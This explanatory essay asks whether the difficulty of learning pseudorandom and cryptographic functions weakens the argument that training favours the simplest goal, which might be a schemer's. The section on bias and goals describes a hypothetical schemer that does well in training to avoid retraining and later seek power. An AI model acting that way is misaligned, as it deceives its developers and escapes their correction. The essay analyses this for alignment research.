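# Does the hardness of learning affect which goals training selects?

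## What is being argued about?

Some arguments that future AI systems will deceive their developers depend on the claim that, of all the goals a system could end up with, training tends to produce the one with the shortest description. One objection from learning theory is that certain functions have very short descriptions, yet no efficient algorithm can learn them from examples if standard cryptographic assumptions hold. A short description therefore doesn't guarantee that training will find the function. Defenders of the original claim can reply that cryptographers designed these functions to be unlearnable, and that real data look nothing like them. The counterargument is that functions can be hard to learn even when nobody designed them to be. These arguments concern functions in general, and it is not obvious whether they should change anyone's expectations about the goals of trained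 networks.

### Description length and the universal prior

The description length of an object, or its Kolmogorov complexity (K for short), is the length in bits of the shortest program that produces it. Take two strings of a million bits each. The first alternates 0 and 1, so a program can produce it by printing "01" half a million times, which takes a few dozen characters, or a few hundred bits. The second records a million flips of a fair coin. Almost certainly, no program much shorter than the string itself will print it, because there are far fewer short programs than strings. Fewer than one in a million strings of that length have a program that saves more than 20 bits. For the rest, little improves on a program that contains the whole string and a command to print it. The same applies to functions. A tiny program can answer 1 if a number is even, but a table of a million arbitrary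 answers needs a long one.

The count depends on the programming language. Any general-purpose language can imitate any other through a translator, so changing the language adds at most a constant, the length of the translator. Theorists often ignore this constant, but the philosopher Tom Sterkenburg points out in *Solomonoff Induction* (2026) that it becomes negligible only if we fix the two languages first and then consider longer and longer strings. For a single string, a contrived choice of language can make the difference arbitrarily large. A goal is also a single object, so which goal counts as the shortest can depend on the language chosen.

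In 1964 Ray Solomonoff turned the preference for short programs into a theory of prediction. Every program gets a starting weight of 2^(−length), so one extra bit halves the weight and ten extra bits cut it about a thousandfold. As data come in, the predictor discards every program whose output contradicts them and lets the survivors vote by weight. In symbols, the weight of a string x is

M(x) = Σ 2^(−|p|),

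where the sum runs over the programs p whose output begins with x (leaving out any program that merely adds unread bits to a shorter one), and |p| is the length of p. The predicted probability that the next bit is 1 is M(x1)/M(x). This M is the universal prior.

If a predictor has weight w in the mixture, the mixture gives the data at least w times the probability that the predictor gives them, because that product is one of the terms in the mixture's sum. The mixture's total error, measured in bits, therefore exceeds the predictor's by at most −log₂ w, which is roughly the length of the predictor's description. So learning a pattern with a 300-bit description adds at most about 300 bits of error, however long the data run. This means the learner needs little data to find short patterns.

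These definitions don't count running time, so two programs of the same length are equally simple even if one answers at once and the other would run for billions of years. Perfect chess is simple by this measure, because the rules plus an instruction to search every continuation would fit on a few pages, though no computer could finish the search. The definitions also leave out how hard it is to find a program. Solomonoff's predictor starts with every program already available. No computer can run it exactly, and Furman (2026), in *Deep learning as program synthesis*, notes that even the approximate versions are exponentially slow. For this dispute, the difficulty of finding a program matters more than the time it takes to run, because the troublesome functions run quickly once someone has the program.

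### Bias, goals and schemers

Infinitely many curves pass through any finite set of dots on a graph. If a learner draws the straight line, its preference for straight lines must come from something other than the dots. Inductive bias is whatever makes a learner prefer one hypothesis over another when both fit the training data. Every workable learner has one. The universal prior, for example, is a formula that expresses a bias towards short programs.

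The bias of a neural network is much harder to write down. A network is a long list of adjustable numbers, called parameters. Training by gradient descent starts with random values and repeatedly nudges them in the direction that reduces the error on the examples. Nobody writes "prefer short programs" into that procedure, but some bias must still be at work. Furman recounts a 2017 experiment in which the same image-recognition network generalised well from real labels and also memorised completely random ones. It could have memorised the real labels too, which would have taught it nothing about new pictures.

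A model's goal is what its behaviour aims at, as distinct from its knowledge of the world and its ability to plan. Suppose developers train a model to collect gold coins in a game. Its knowledge would include where coins tend to lie, how walls work and perhaps how the scoring works. Two models with identical knowledge could still have different goals, such as collecting gold coins, getting a high score, or something else that collecting coins helped achieve. Training corrects a false belief about walls because the belief loses the model points, but it does not correct an unintended goal that leads to the same moves during training as the intended one.

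A schemer is a model that performs well in training as a means to gaining power later, for goals its developers did not intend. For example, a model that wanted as many gold coins as possible over all of time might be a schemer. If it understood that its developers would retrain it if they discovered this goal, it could perform well until they were no longer able to. *Scheming AIs* (Carlsmith, 2023), the usual reference, distinguishes schemers from systems that merely pretend to be better behaved than they are, and from systems that understand their training process and seek reward for some other reason. Carlsmith put the probability of substantial scheming at about 25 per cent for a goal-directed, somewhat better-than-human model that understands its situation and is trained by the standard methods of the day on varied, long-running tasks. Carlsmith thinks schemers' goals can probably be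 simpler in some sense, but gives this little independent weight in the estimate.

### Hard for some cases or hard for most

The reply and the counter rely on two different meanings of "hard." Axios' *AI's assault on the impossible* (2026) uses Sudoku as an everyday example of a problem whose solutions are laborious to find but quick to check. The same example works here if the grids can be any size. A solving method is called efficient if its running time grows no faster than some fixed power of the grid's size.

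Worst-case hardness means that every efficient solving method fails on at least some puzzles. Those puzzles may be rare, or so contrived that only an expert could construct one, and every puzzle in a newspaper might still be easy. Average-case hardness is stronger. It requires a quick way to generate puzzles at random, and it means that every efficient solving method fails on a substantial share of the puzzles generated. Cryptography needs average-case hardness because a cipher that resisted attack only for a few unusual keys would protect almost nobody.

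Both kinds of hardness are unproven assumptions for the problems that matter here. Whether every problem with quickly checkable solutions can also be solved quickly is the P versus NP question, which Axios still described as unsettled in late November 2026. If P equals NP, the cryptographic functions behind the objection cannot exist. Recent results point in both directions. The Czech site Root.cz, in *OpenAI a Anthropic předložily důkazy 47 let staré hypotézy VP ≠ VNP* (2026), reports that the two companies published proofs on 23 November that VP ≠ VNP, an algebraic analogue of P ≠ NP. This does not settle P versus NP, but the complexity theorist Scott Aaronson wrote that for the first time a proof of P ≠ NP felt as if it might not be far off. Twyman, in *Another AI Breakthrough*, describes an OpenAI result against the Exponential Time Hypothesis, the conjecture that for the hardest problems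 of this kind, each added piece roughly doubles the work. OpenAI's method for one famous family of these problems still slows down enormously as they grow, but far less than the conjecture predicts. Ryan Williams of MIT said that computer scientists should now give more weight to the possibility that P equals NP, while OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, said that it probably still does not. Even a proof of P ≠ NP would establish only worst-case hardness, whereas the objection from cryptography needs average-case hardness.

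### The argument in four steps

With these terms in place, the argument from simplicity to schemers goes like this:

1. Ideal induction, meaning prediction with the universal prior, favours the shortest description that fits the data.
2. Training a neural network resembles ideal induction.
3. So training favours the shortest goal that fits the training data.
4. The shortest such goal is likely to be a schemer's.

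Step 1 is close to a definition. Step 4 relies on the variety of goals that would give a model reason to scheme. Because there are so many, a process that favors short goals has more of them to choose from, and one may well be shorter than anything like "follow instructions honestly". Step 3 does not strictly follow from the first two steps, though it appears to. Ideal induction ranks whole programs by length, and a goal is only one part of what a network computes, so a preference for short programs need not be a preference for short goals.

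The argument depends most on step 2, and many people have proposed versions of it. Furman's essay, from January 2026, is the fullest recent statement. Furman hypothesises that deep learning works because it searches tractably for simple programs built from reusable parts. He doesn't claim the idea is original. He describes it as common among researchers at the leading AI companies, and names the DeepMind co-founder Shane Legg and the OpenAI co-founder Ilya Sutskever among the people Solomonoff's theory influenced. In *Deep Learning is cheap Solomonoff induction?*, a dialogue between Lucius, Kaarel and Dmitry from December 2024, Lucius sketches a mechanism in which many more settings of a network's parameters implement a simple function than a complicated one, so a random setting already favours simple functions exponentially before any data arrive. Mingard, Rees and colleagues, in *Deep neural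 networks have an inbuilt Occam's razor*, find a bias of roughly this kind in networks that learn yes-or-no functions, and argue that this bias and the structure of the data together explain why networks generalise.

Sterkenburg thinks the comparison with Solomonoff is close to empty. Any prediction method that a computer can run counts as an approximation to Solomonoff's predictor under some choice of universal language and some limit on resources, so calling deep learning an approximation rules nothing out. This objection seems right about the slogan, but it has less force against a measured bias towards one named kind of simplicity, which Sterkenburg allows is interesting and possibly significant. However, the existence of such a bias is a much weaker claim than step 2, and step 3 does not follow from it without further evidence.

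### The objection, the reply and the counter

The objection from learning hardness is also aimed at step 2, but is more specific. In the discussion under the essay, a reader asked whether networks favour functions according to how likely random parameters are to compute them, as Solomonoff's predictor does. Furman guessed that this might be 80 per cent of the explanation, but gave pseudorandom functions as an exception. A pseudorandom function is quick to compute and depends on a short secret key, yet no efficient algorithm can tell its outputs from random ones. An ideal learner can find the function because it considers every setting of a large enough network's parameters, including one that encodes the whole function and its key. Gradient descent will practically never find that setting, because a method that could do so in reasonable time could also break codes.

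Kaarel and Dmitry make a similar point using parity, the function that reports whether an odd number of certain hidden input bits are 1. Describing it takes little more than listing the hidden bits. Kaarel remarks that it is hard to train networks to find these bits, although simple linear algebra can recover them. Lucius accepts that what gradient descent can find matters a great deal, and says the original picture is deliberately simplified.

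The reply is that none of this applies to the targets networks are trained on in practice. Step 2 would then fail for ciphers and puzzles but hold for photographs, prose and the rest of the world. Furman says something close to this in the same discussion, arguing that networks generalise only because the learner is biased towards simplicity and real tasks tend to have simple solutions. This isn't enough to defend step 2, because a pseudorandom function also has a short description. The reply requires real tasks to have solutions that are both short and findable by training, which is a claim about the world that no theorem about short programs can establish.

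Dmitry makes the sweeping counterclaim that the solution the ideal prior would pick is not learnable "in any interesting real-world context". The dialogue supports this with examples but no general proof. A more careful counter depends on what "artificial" means. If it means that someone hand-picked the hard case, average-case hardness answers the objection, because efficient learners fail on a pseudorandom function for nearly every key, including keys that nobody chose. If it means that someone designed the whole family of functions, the objection usually holds for pseudorandom functions, and answering it requires hard families that nobody designed, preferably including some that resemble real data.

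No single published exchange contains this whole dispute. Furman's essay and the 2024 dialogue are about why networks generalise, and they supply step 2 and the objection to it. The step from short goals to schemers comes from Carlsmith's *Simplicity arguments for scheming*, a section of the 2023 report that responds largely to the AI safety researcher Evan Hubinger. Carlsmith reads Hubinger as imagining that training selects a model with probability proportionate to its simplicity, which is close to steps 2 and 3, but does not assume this is true. Carlsmith also sets aside arguments about what an unlimited search for the shortest program would find. The reason Carlsmith finds most persuasive for expecting simplicity to matter is that an algorithm that uses fewer parameters leaves more of them free for other work that earns reward. The four steps thus make a stronger claim than the argument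 Carlsmith weighs, and an objection to step 2 does not necessarily apply to both.

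## Why can a function with a short description be impossible to learn?

A short description reduces the amount of data needed to single out a function, but it may not help anyone find the function from that data. Cryptography relies on this difficulty, because a cipher is a short program containing a secret key, and an eavesdropper who could learn the program from examples could read the messages it encrypts.

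Bogdanov and Rosen open *Pseudorandom Functions* with a challenge from Alan Turing. He had set up a small program on a Manchester computer that replied to one sixteen-figure number with another within two seconds, and he would "defy anyone to learn from these replies" enough to predict the reply to an untried number. In *How to Construct Random Functions*, Goldreich, Goldwasser and Micali (1983) defined this kind of unpredictability exactly and showed how to achieve it, assuming the existence of one-way functions, which are easy to compute but hard to invert on almost all inputs.

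### Pseudorandom functions

A pseudorandom function is really a family of functions, with one member for each value of a secret key. Write n for the length of the key s in bits, and F_s for the function with that key. In the simplest case, F_s takes an input x of k bits and returns a single bit. The family must meet two conditions:

- **Easy to evaluate.** Anyone who has s and x can compute F_s(x) in time polynomial in n.
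- **Pseudorandom.** If someone picks s at random and hides it, no efficient algorithm can tell F_s from a truly random function R.

R is a table of 2^k independent coin flips, one for each input. The algorithm that tries to tell the two apart is a distinguisher, D. It may ask for the unknown function's value at any inputs it likes, choosing each in the light of earlier answers, and then outputs 1 or 0. Its advantage is

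|Pr[D outputs 1 when the function is F_s] − Pr[D outputs 1 when the function is R]|,

where the probabilities cover the choice of s, the choice of R and D's own coin flips. The second condition requires every efficient distinguisher's advantage to be negligible, which means that it eventually falls below 1/n^c for every constant c as the key gets longer.

An observer with unlimited time could tell a pseudorandom function from a random one by checking every key. A family with 128-bit keys has at most 2^128 members, but there are 2^(2^128) functions from 128 bits to one bit, so a random function almost certainly matches no key. The definition of pseudorandomness therefore only covers observers who don't have time for that check.

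The construction starts from a pseudorandom generator G, which stretches n random bits into 2n bits that no efficient algorithm can tell from coin flips. To compute F_s(x) for a k-bit input x, a program applies G to s and keeps the left half of the result if the first bit of x is 0, or the right half if it is 1. It then applies G to that half, uses the second bit of x to choose again, and continues through the last bit of x. The first bit of the final string is the output. The bits of x select one path through a binary tree with 2^k endpoints, and the program is a short loop around G that computes only the k steps on that path.

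To see why the answers look random, we can replace the strings on the tree with real coin flips, one branching at a time. A distinguisher that makes q queries reaches at most kq branchings. If it could distinguish the fully replaced tree from the original with advantage ε, it could detect some single replacement with advantage at least ε/(kq), which would break G.

### From a learner to a distinguisher

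Suppose that someone had an efficient learner L for this family. Given q examples of the form (x, F_s(x)) with random x, L outputs a predictor h that is right on 75 per cent of fresh inputs. Then the following distinguisher would work:

1. Ask for the unknown function's values at q random inputs.
2. Train L on these examples to get h.
3. Draw another random input x* and compute the prediction h(x*).
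4. Ask for the true value at x*. Output 1 if the prediction was right and 0 if it was wrong.

If the unknown function is F_s, the distinguisher outputs 1 with probability 0.75. If it is R, the value at x* is a coin flip unrelated to the training data, so any prediction is right with probability one half, unless x* repeats a training input. With a million examples and 128-bit inputs, the chance of a repeat is about 3 × 10^−33. The distinguisher's advantage is therefore about 0.25, and it is efficient because L is. But no efficient distinguisher can have such an advantage against a pseudorandom function, so L cannot exist.

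The same steps work for any accuracy. A learner that is right with probability ½ + δ gives a distinguisher with an advantage of about δ, so δ must be negligible. The proof doesn't depend on how L works, so L could be gradient descent on a network with billions of parameters or a method nobody has invented yet. More data doesn't help, because q can be any polynomial in n. Letting L choose its own examples doesn't help either, because the distinguisher can choose its questions too.

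The accuracy so far is an average over keys, so L could still do well on a few of them. A stricter test rules out most of this possibility. The distinguisher now tries h on 1,000 fresh inputs and outputs 1 only if h gets at least 550 right. Suppose L reaches 60 per cent accuracy on one key in a hundred and learns nothing about the rest. On a random member of the family, the distinguisher outputs 1 about one time in a hundred. On a random function it does so less than one time in a thousand, because 550 correct guesses out of 1,000 is more than three standard deviations above chance. If L still did this well as keys grew longer, the difference would break the family's pseudorandomness. So the share of keys on which an efficient learner noticeably beats guessing must be negligible.

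A person designs the family of functions, but the key that picks out one function can be chosen at random, and nearly every key gives a function that is hard to learn. The difficulty arises only when the learner doesn't know in advance which member of a large family it will get. No single function is hard to learn on its own, because a trivial "learner" could have that function's key built in, ignore the data and predict perfectly.

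### The case of a 128-bit key

Suppose the loop and the generator take 300 bits to write in some compact programming language. With a 128-bit key, the whole program is 428 bits long, about the size of 54 letters of plain text. A cipher in everyday use needs longer instructions, but that does not change the comparison below.

The universal prior gives this program a weight of about 2^−428, so the learner's total error is at most about 428 bits. Each wrong prediction adds at least one bit to this total, because the learner assigned the true answer a probability of one half or less. The ideal learner therefore makes at most about 428 mistakes, even on an endless stream of examples.

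A learner that already knows the family and lacks only the 128-bit key needs even fewer examples. Each example rules out about half of the remaining wrong keys. After 128 examples, about one wrong key is left on average, and after 150, the chance that any remain is roughly one in four million. Bogdanov and Rosen give the general rule that the number of random examples needed grows with the logarithm of the number of candidates. For an n-bit key, that number is proportional to n.

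So 150 examples contain practically all the information needed to identify the key, but using that information is hard. There are 2^128 possible keys, or about 3.4 × 10^38. A machine that tested a billion billion keys every second would take about eleven trillion years to test them all, even though each test is easy.

The assumption is that no method is much better than blind search. The usual real-world candidate for a function this hard to learn is AES, the most widely used cipher of its kind, which comes in a version with 128-bit keys. Anthropic's *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (2026) describes a new attack on AES, but it works only on versions with fewer rounds of scrambling than the real cipher and affects no system in use. Strictly speaking, the definition above doesn't apply to a cipher with a fixed key length, because 2^128 is just a large constant. People trust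 AES because a great many attacks on it have failed.

### Formulae, automata and small networks

In 1989 Michael Kearns and Leslie Valiant showed that some quite simple kinds of function are this hard to learn, not just elaborate computations. They used public-key encryption, where anyone can encrypt a message with a published key but only the holder of a private key can decrypt it. Klivans and Sherstov (2006), in *Cryptographic Hardness Results for Learning Intersections of Halfspaces*, rederive the argument and extend it to systems that occasionally decrypt a message wrongly.

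Suppose an eavesdropper wants to read a ciphertext that hides a single bit. The eavesdropper encrypts thousands of random bits with the published key and labels each ciphertext with the bit inside it. These are correct training examples for the decryption function, and they take little computation to make. If a learner trained on them could predict even slightly better than chance, the eavesdropper could apply its predictor to the intercepted ciphertext and break the system. So no efficient algorithm can learn a class of functions that includes the decryption functions of a secure system.

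Kearns and Valiant applied this to three classes:

- Boolean formulae, which combine yes-or-no inputs with AND, OR and NOT
- finite automata, which read their input one symbol at a time and have a limited number of internal states
- threshold circuits with a constant number of layers, in which each gate checks whether a weighted sum of its inputs passes a threshold, as in a crude neural network

Kearns and Valiant assumed that three problems about large numbers are hard: inverting the RSA cipher, recognising squares modulo a composite number, and factoring products of two primes of a certain type. RSA decryption raises the ciphertext to a secret power, which looks too complicated for a small formula. They avoided this problem by including the ciphertext's repeated squares in each example. The person encrypting can compute these squares easily, and the function left to learn only multiplies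 a secret selection of them together.

Klivans and Sherstov proved a similar result for intersections of halfspaces, which have a simple geometry. A halfspace is a rule that answers 1 if a weighted sum of the inputs exceeds a threshold, so its boundary is flat. An intersection of halfspaces answers 1 only if all of its halfspaces do. Efficient algorithms can learn a single halfspace, but when Klivans and Sherstov wrote, nobody had an efficient general method for learning an intersection of even two. They proved that if a certain lattice problem is hard, no efficient algorithm can learn intersections of n^ε halfspaces in n dimensions, for any constant ε above zero.

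A lattice is the regular grid of points formed by adding whole-number multiples of some basis vectors. The problem is to find the lattice's shortest nonzero vector, given that it is shorter than every lattice vector not parallel to it by a factor of roughly n^1.5. For halfspaces with small weights, Klivans and Sherstov instead assumed that two related lattice problems are hard even for quantum computers. Their results also cover depth-2 networks of majority gates, which have a single hidden layer and are among the simplest neural networks.

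These proofs also rely on preprocessed inputs. The decryption functions contain parity, which no intersection of polynomially many halfspaces can compute. Klivans and Sherstov therefore added products of pairs of bits to each example, so that part of the calculation is done before the learner sees the example.

The lattice assumption has an advantage over the ones about large numbers. An efficient way to break the encryption systems that Klivans and Sherstov use would solve every instance of the lattice problem. So if the lattice problem is hard in the worst case, learning is hard on average. Nobody knows how to get from worst-case to average-case hardness for factoring.

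### Which learner, which inputs and which target?

Some hardness results apply only to proper learning, where the learner must give its answer in a particular form, and the difficulty can disappear if another form is allowed. Take rules of the form "A or B or C", where each letter stands for a list of requirements that must all hold. Learning such a rule in that form is hard unless randomised algorithms can efficiently solve every problem whose solutions are quick to check. But any such rule is equivalent to one long list of requirements of the form "a or b or c", where a, b and c come from lists A, B and C. A learner that may answer in this second form can learn the rule quickly by writing down every possible requirement of this kind, at most a million for fifty yes-or-no features, and crossing out any that a positive example violates.

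Improper learning lets the learner output any predictor that runs efficiently. Hardness results for improper learning are much stronger, because the learner can't get around them by representing its predictor differently. They are also the relevant kind for deep learning, where people routinely train networks far larger than the target function requires. Before Klivans and Sherstov, the general hardness results for intersections of halfspaces covered only proper learning. Their results also cover improper learning, as do those of Kearns and Valiant and the result for pseudorandom functions, because each proof uses only the learner's predictions.

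For pseudorandom functions with uniformly random inputs, the full statement is as follows. For every efficient learner L and every constant c, once n is large enough,

Pr[h is right on at least ½ + 1/n^c of all inputs] ≤ 1/n^c,

where the probability covers the random key, the training examples and L's own coin flips. The order matters: the learner comes first, and the few keys on which it succeeds may differ from one learner to the next. The other results have the same general shape, but with different inputs and targets.

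| | Pseudorandom functions | Kearns and Valiant | Klivans and Sherstov |
|---|---|---|---|
| Learner | Any efficient algorithm, even one that chooses its own examples | Any efficient algorithm that learns from random examples | Any efficient algorithm that learns from random examples |
| Inputs | Uniformly random strings | Encryptions of random bits, with extra values | Encryptions of random bits, with extra values |
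| Target | The function for a random key | Decryption with a random private key | Decryption with a random private key |
| Accuracy out of reach | Noticeably above 50% | Noticeably above 50% | Noticeably above 50% |
| Assumption | One-way functions exist | Problems about large numbers are hard | Lattice problems are hard |

The row for inputs describes a limitation that is easy to overlook. In textbooks, the statement that depth-2 networks are hard to learn usually means that every efficient learner fails for some network and some distribution of inputs. The proof uses a distribution of ciphertexts, and the same networks could be easy to learn on other inputs. Klivans and Sherstov mention a later result by Michael Kharitonov that removes this limitation for constant-depth circuits. It holds for uniformly random inputs, even if the learner can query the label of any input, but it assumes that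 a particular pseudorandom generator is secure.

### How secure are the assumptions?

These results all depend on an unproven assumption. If P equalled NP, a key that is easy to check against 150 examples would also be easy to find. P ≠ NP may not be enough, however, and the exact condition is that one-way functions exist. Given a one-way function, cryptographers can build a pseudorandom generator and then the tree described above. Conversely, a pseudorandom function F gives a one-way function that turns a key s into a long list of values F_s(1), F_s(2) and so on. It is hard to invert because that would mean finding a key that fits the list.

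OpenAI has refuted one of the more specific assumptions, the Exponential Time Hypothesis. Computational Complexity's *The Exponential Time Refutation* (2026) gives the new algorithm's running time for n variables as about 2 to the power of n log log n/√(log n), up to a constant factor in the exponent. That running time eventually exceeds every polynomial, so one-way functions could still exist.

The problems about large numbers that Kearns and Valiant used look less secure. A large enough quantum computer could solve them, so their theorems apply only to learners on ordinary computers. Recent discoveries may also threaten these problems. Matishak and Martin (2026), in *Feds*, report that three US agencies announced on 2 December 2026 that AI companies had disclosed discoveries affecting some cryptographic systems now in use, though without "an immediate and widespread threat". The next day,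 a British official confirmed a new and valid discovery but declined to name the algorithms, according to Martin (2026), in *UK cyber agency confirms new encryption threat, separate from Anthropic research*. It is not public whether that discovery affects RSA or factoring.

Anthropic's November quantum algorithm does not affect Klivans and Sherstov's assumptions, which concern lattices without special structure. CIRG's *Initial Assessment of Anthropic’s Findings on Lattice Cryptography* (2026), by a group of cryptographers, explains that the attack exploits the algebraic structure of certain other lattices and that Anthropic reported no better attack on unstructured ones.

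An attack on RSA or on lattice problems would undermine the theorems that depend on that problem being hard, but pseudorandom functions could still exist as long as some other one-way function exists. To rule them out, someone would have to show that every easily computed function is easy to invert on a substantial share of its inputs.

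## How far does the reply go that hard functions are artificial?

The training examples in Klivans and Sherstov's proof are encryptions of random bits, unlike the data used to train image classifiers. Shamir (2016) wrote in *Distribution-Specific Hardness of Learning Neural Networks* that theorems of this kind rely on "rather artificial constructions, quite different than the real-world problems" on which networks do well. Zhao (2026) also remarks in *From Approximation to Emergence*, a book on deep learning theory, that Klivans and Sherstov's hard distribution "is not a natural image or language distribution". Networks do learn from photographs and prose, so something must make these easier to learn from than ciphertexts.

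The reply can go further and object to the usual definition of learning. That definition requires a learner to succeed on every distribution of inputs, including distributions from which no efficient process could draw even one example. In *Samplability makes learning easier*, Blanc, Koch and colleagues (2025) construct a class of functions that takes exponentially many examples to learn under the usual definition, but that an efficient algorithm can learn whenever an efficient process generates the inputs. Each function in the class is arbitrary on a particular set of inputs and 0 everywhere else. An efficient process almost never generates inputs from this set, apart from a limited number that it can memorise. A learner can therefore memorise the labels it has seen, answer 0 to everything else, and rarely be wrong.

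This rules out some hard cases, but not the ones in the previous section, because encrypting a random bit takes a fraction of a second and producing a uniformly random string is even easier. Blanc and colleagues also cite a 1993 result by Blum, Furst, Kearns and Lipton that if one-way functions don't exist, learning is easy on average whenever an efficient process generates the inputs. So the remaining hard cases are closely tied to cryptography, and the reply works only if some other property separates real data from ciphers.

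### Why might natural targets be easy?

There are 256^1,000,000 possible greyscale images with a million pixels and 256 shades, so no network could store a separate answer for each. Lin, Tegmark and Rolnick (2016) offer one possible explanation of why networks can learn anyway. In *Why does deep and cheap learning work so well?*, they argue that the laws of physics generate only a tiny fraction of the conceivable data sets, and that small networks happen to suit much the same fraction.

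Their example is a microphone that records air pressure at n moments. In physics, the formula that governs the probability of such a recording is usually a polynomial of low degree, between 2 and 4. With 1,000 moments, a general quadratic formula has 501,501 coefficients. If each moment directly affects only its neighbours, which physicists call locality, about 2,000 remain. If the same rule also applies at every moment, which is a symmetry, only three remain. Lin and colleagues add that natural data often arise in stages. An image of a cat depends on the animal's posture and colouring, then on the viewpoint, then on the background. A deep network can undo such stages one at a time.

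Lin and colleagues say their paper is about how compactly networks can express functions, not how fast networks learn them. They also warn that a simple formula usually becomes complicated if we leave out some of the variables or observe only generic functions of them. Ciphers scramble data like this on purpose, and they run on chips that obey the laws of physics. For drawings, text and music, Lin and colleagues argue only that these should resemble the natural data that inspired them more than they resemble random functions. That is plausible but unproven, and it may extend to what people want from an AI system.

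A second candidate is composition. *Why and When Can Deep -- but Not Shallow -- Networks Avoid the Curse* (Poggio et al., 2016) conjectures that networks generalise well on image recognition partly because the task is compositional, meaning that the target is made of small functions that each take only a few inputs and feed into one another. *The Physics of Data and Tasks*, a 2025 thesis, still names locality and compositionality as two key principles of deep learning.

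By the bounds in *Position* (Danhofer, D'Ascenzo and colleagues, 2025), which Poggio co-wrote, a network with one hidden layer can need about 10^100 parameters to approximate a function of 100 inputs to within 0.1. A deep network that copies the function's structure needs about 10,000, leaving constants aside. But *Position* also proves that every efficiently computable function is compositional in this sense, because a computer can evaluate it with a circuit of small gates. That includes every pseudorandom function. Danhofer and colleagues cite the theorem of Goldreich, Goldwasser and Micali and accept the consequence that this kind of structure allows a compact representation but does not guarantee efficient learning.

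Their more promising suggestion is that learning becomes feasible if the training set includes examples for each of the small functions, not just for the final output. Text often contains such intermediate steps, in worked solutions and explanations. The pseudorandom tree in the previous section shows how much they can help. Someone who saw the two strings directly below the secret key could compute the function on every input without learning the key. So a function that is infeasible to learn from questions and answers alone can become easy to learn when the data also includes the intermediate steps.

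Goldblum and colleagues (2023), in *The No Free Lunch Theorem, Kolmogorov Complexity*, propose a third candidate, description length. The "no free lunch" theorems show that no learner can do well on all problems. They respond that the problems we care about share a great deal of structure, that highly complex data are extremely rare in practice, and that the biases of neural networks match this. They point out that a preference for simple labellings is enough for learning when the labels are simple. This is true of an ideal learner with unlimited time but not of an efficient one, since the pseudorandom function in the previous section had a description of only 428 bits.

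All three candidates help explain why a modest network can contain the right answer, or why a modest amount of data could identify it. Apart from the suggestion about intermediate steps, they don't explain how training finds it.

### Well-behaved inputs or well-behaved targets

Theorists have also tested specific definitions of "natural". A learning task consists of a source of inputs and a target function that labels them. Shamir gave evidence that it is not enough for only one of these to be well behaved to rule out hard cases.

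Shamir proves that for any simple target network with one hidden layer, there is some source of inputs on which a broad class of efficient algorithms fails, as long as no neuron's weights are a combination of the others'. The class consists of algorithms whose predictions stay the same when all the inputs are stretched, rotated or skewed. The result can't cover every algorithm, because one could have the network built in. Plain gradient descent's predictions stay the same only under rotation, but it belongs to the class if the data are first "whitened". Whitening rescales the data to have the same spread in every direction, and is common in practice.

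The proof uses this indifference. Stretching and skewing the inputs can make a well-behaved network look like any other of the same size, so an algorithm that could learn the well-behaved network on all inputs could also learn the badly behaved ones. That would contradict an established assumption that certain random logic problems are hard.

For the other half of the result, Shamir draws the inputs from a Gaussian distribution, the many-dimensional version of the bell curve, and makes the target a wave, such as the cosine of a weighted sum of the inputs. The learner has to find the direction in which the wave travels. But if the waves are closely spaced and there are many inputs, the gradient is almost the same for every direction. The differences are exponentially small, so rounding errors and sampling noise hide them. This holds for any network trained on the task and requires no unproven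 assumption, but it applies only to gradient-based methods.

Song, Vempala and colleagues (2017), in *On the Complexity of Learning Neural Networks*, obtained a similar result for a wider class of methods called statistical query algorithms. These use only approximate averages over many examples, such as the gradient on a batch. Their hard targets are smooth functions that a small network with one hidden layer can compute exactly. An algorithm needs exponentially many averages to learn these functions if each average is about as accurate as a moderately sized batch would give, even when the inputs follow a distribution as simple as a Gaussian.

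They also trained networks on these targets, varying the architecture, learning rate and batch size. Once the product of the target's sharpness and the square root of the number of inputs passed a threshold, the trained network did no better than one that always gave the same answer. This happened even with few inputs, so the difficulty isn't confined to very large problems.

A defender of the reply can fairly object that tight waves in a hidden direction are artificial too. But it is no longer enough to say only that real inputs are smooth, or only that real targets are ordinary. As Shamir concludes, an explanation of why networks learn has to make assumptions about the inputs and the targets together.

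### Gaussian inputs and ordinary weights

Li, Zadik and Zampetakis (2024), in *On the Hardness of Learning One Hidden Layer Neural Networks*, extended the hardness result for Gaussian inputs to every efficient algorithm, whether or not it uses gradients. The target is again a network with one hidden layer, which needs to be only somewhat wider than the square root of the number of inputs, and the labels have a little Gaussian noise. They prove that an efficient algorithm that did even slightly better than always predicting the average label would yield a fast quantum algorithm for estimating the length of the shortest vector in a lattice. This problem concerns general lattices, not the structured ones that Anthropic's November algorithm attacks.

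Their proof also uses a wave. Cryptographers already had reason to believe that if someone takes a weighted sum of Gaussian inputs, keeps only the part after the decimal point and adds noise, no efficient algorithm can tell the result from random numbers. Li and colleagues show that a network with one hidden layer can reproduce a zigzag exactly over as long a range as necessary, so an algorithm that learned such networks could detect the pattern hidden in those numbers.

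In these networks, every neuron's weights point along the same hidden line. That is an extreme coincidence, so the objection that the functions are artificial is strong here. *Computational Complexity of Learning Neural Networks* (Daniely, Srebro and Vardi, 2023) describes an earlier algorithm by Awasthi and colleagues that efficiently learns networks with one hidden layer from Gaussian inputs, provided that the weights are non-degenerate, which rules out coincidences of this kind. Adding a small random number to each weight almost certainly makes the weights non-degenerate, so this change is enough to make a hard target of this shape learnable when the labels are noise-free.

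Daniely and colleagues asked whether the same remedy, randomly perturbing the weights, works for deeper networks. With one more layer, learning is still hard even when the inputs are Gaussian and all the weights of an adversary's chosen network are perturbed. With one hidden layer, the remedy works for Gaussian inputs but fails when the inputs are random bits with a little noise added.

These proofs assume that local pseudorandom generators exist. Such a generator turns a short random string into a longer one that looks random, although each output bit depends on only a constant number of input bits. Natural data seemed easy to learn partly because each part depends on only a few others. In the physicists' version of this property those few are neighbours, whereas in the generator they are chosen at random. Still, having few connections is clearly not enough to make data easy to learn.

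The nudge also leaves most of the adversary's design in place, whereas a network with entirely random weights would have no designer at all.

### Data on a low-dimensional surface

A photograph may have a million pixels, but photographs of faces vary in far fewer ways, such as angle, lighting and expression. The manifold hypothesis is that real data lie on or near a smooth surface with far fewer dimensions than the space around it. Kiani, Wang and Weber (2024) studied how this affects the difficulty of learning in *Hardness of Learning Neural Networks under the Manifold Hypothesis*.

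Functions can be hard to learn even when their inputs lie on a low-dimensional, gently curved surface. Kiani and colleagues construct a smooth one-dimensional curve that winds through exponentially many corners of a high-dimensional cube. Inputs from the curve look much like random strings of bits, so the known proofs that parity is hard to learn carry over. The hardness results cover both statistical query algorithms and, under a cryptographic assumption, efficient algorithms in general.

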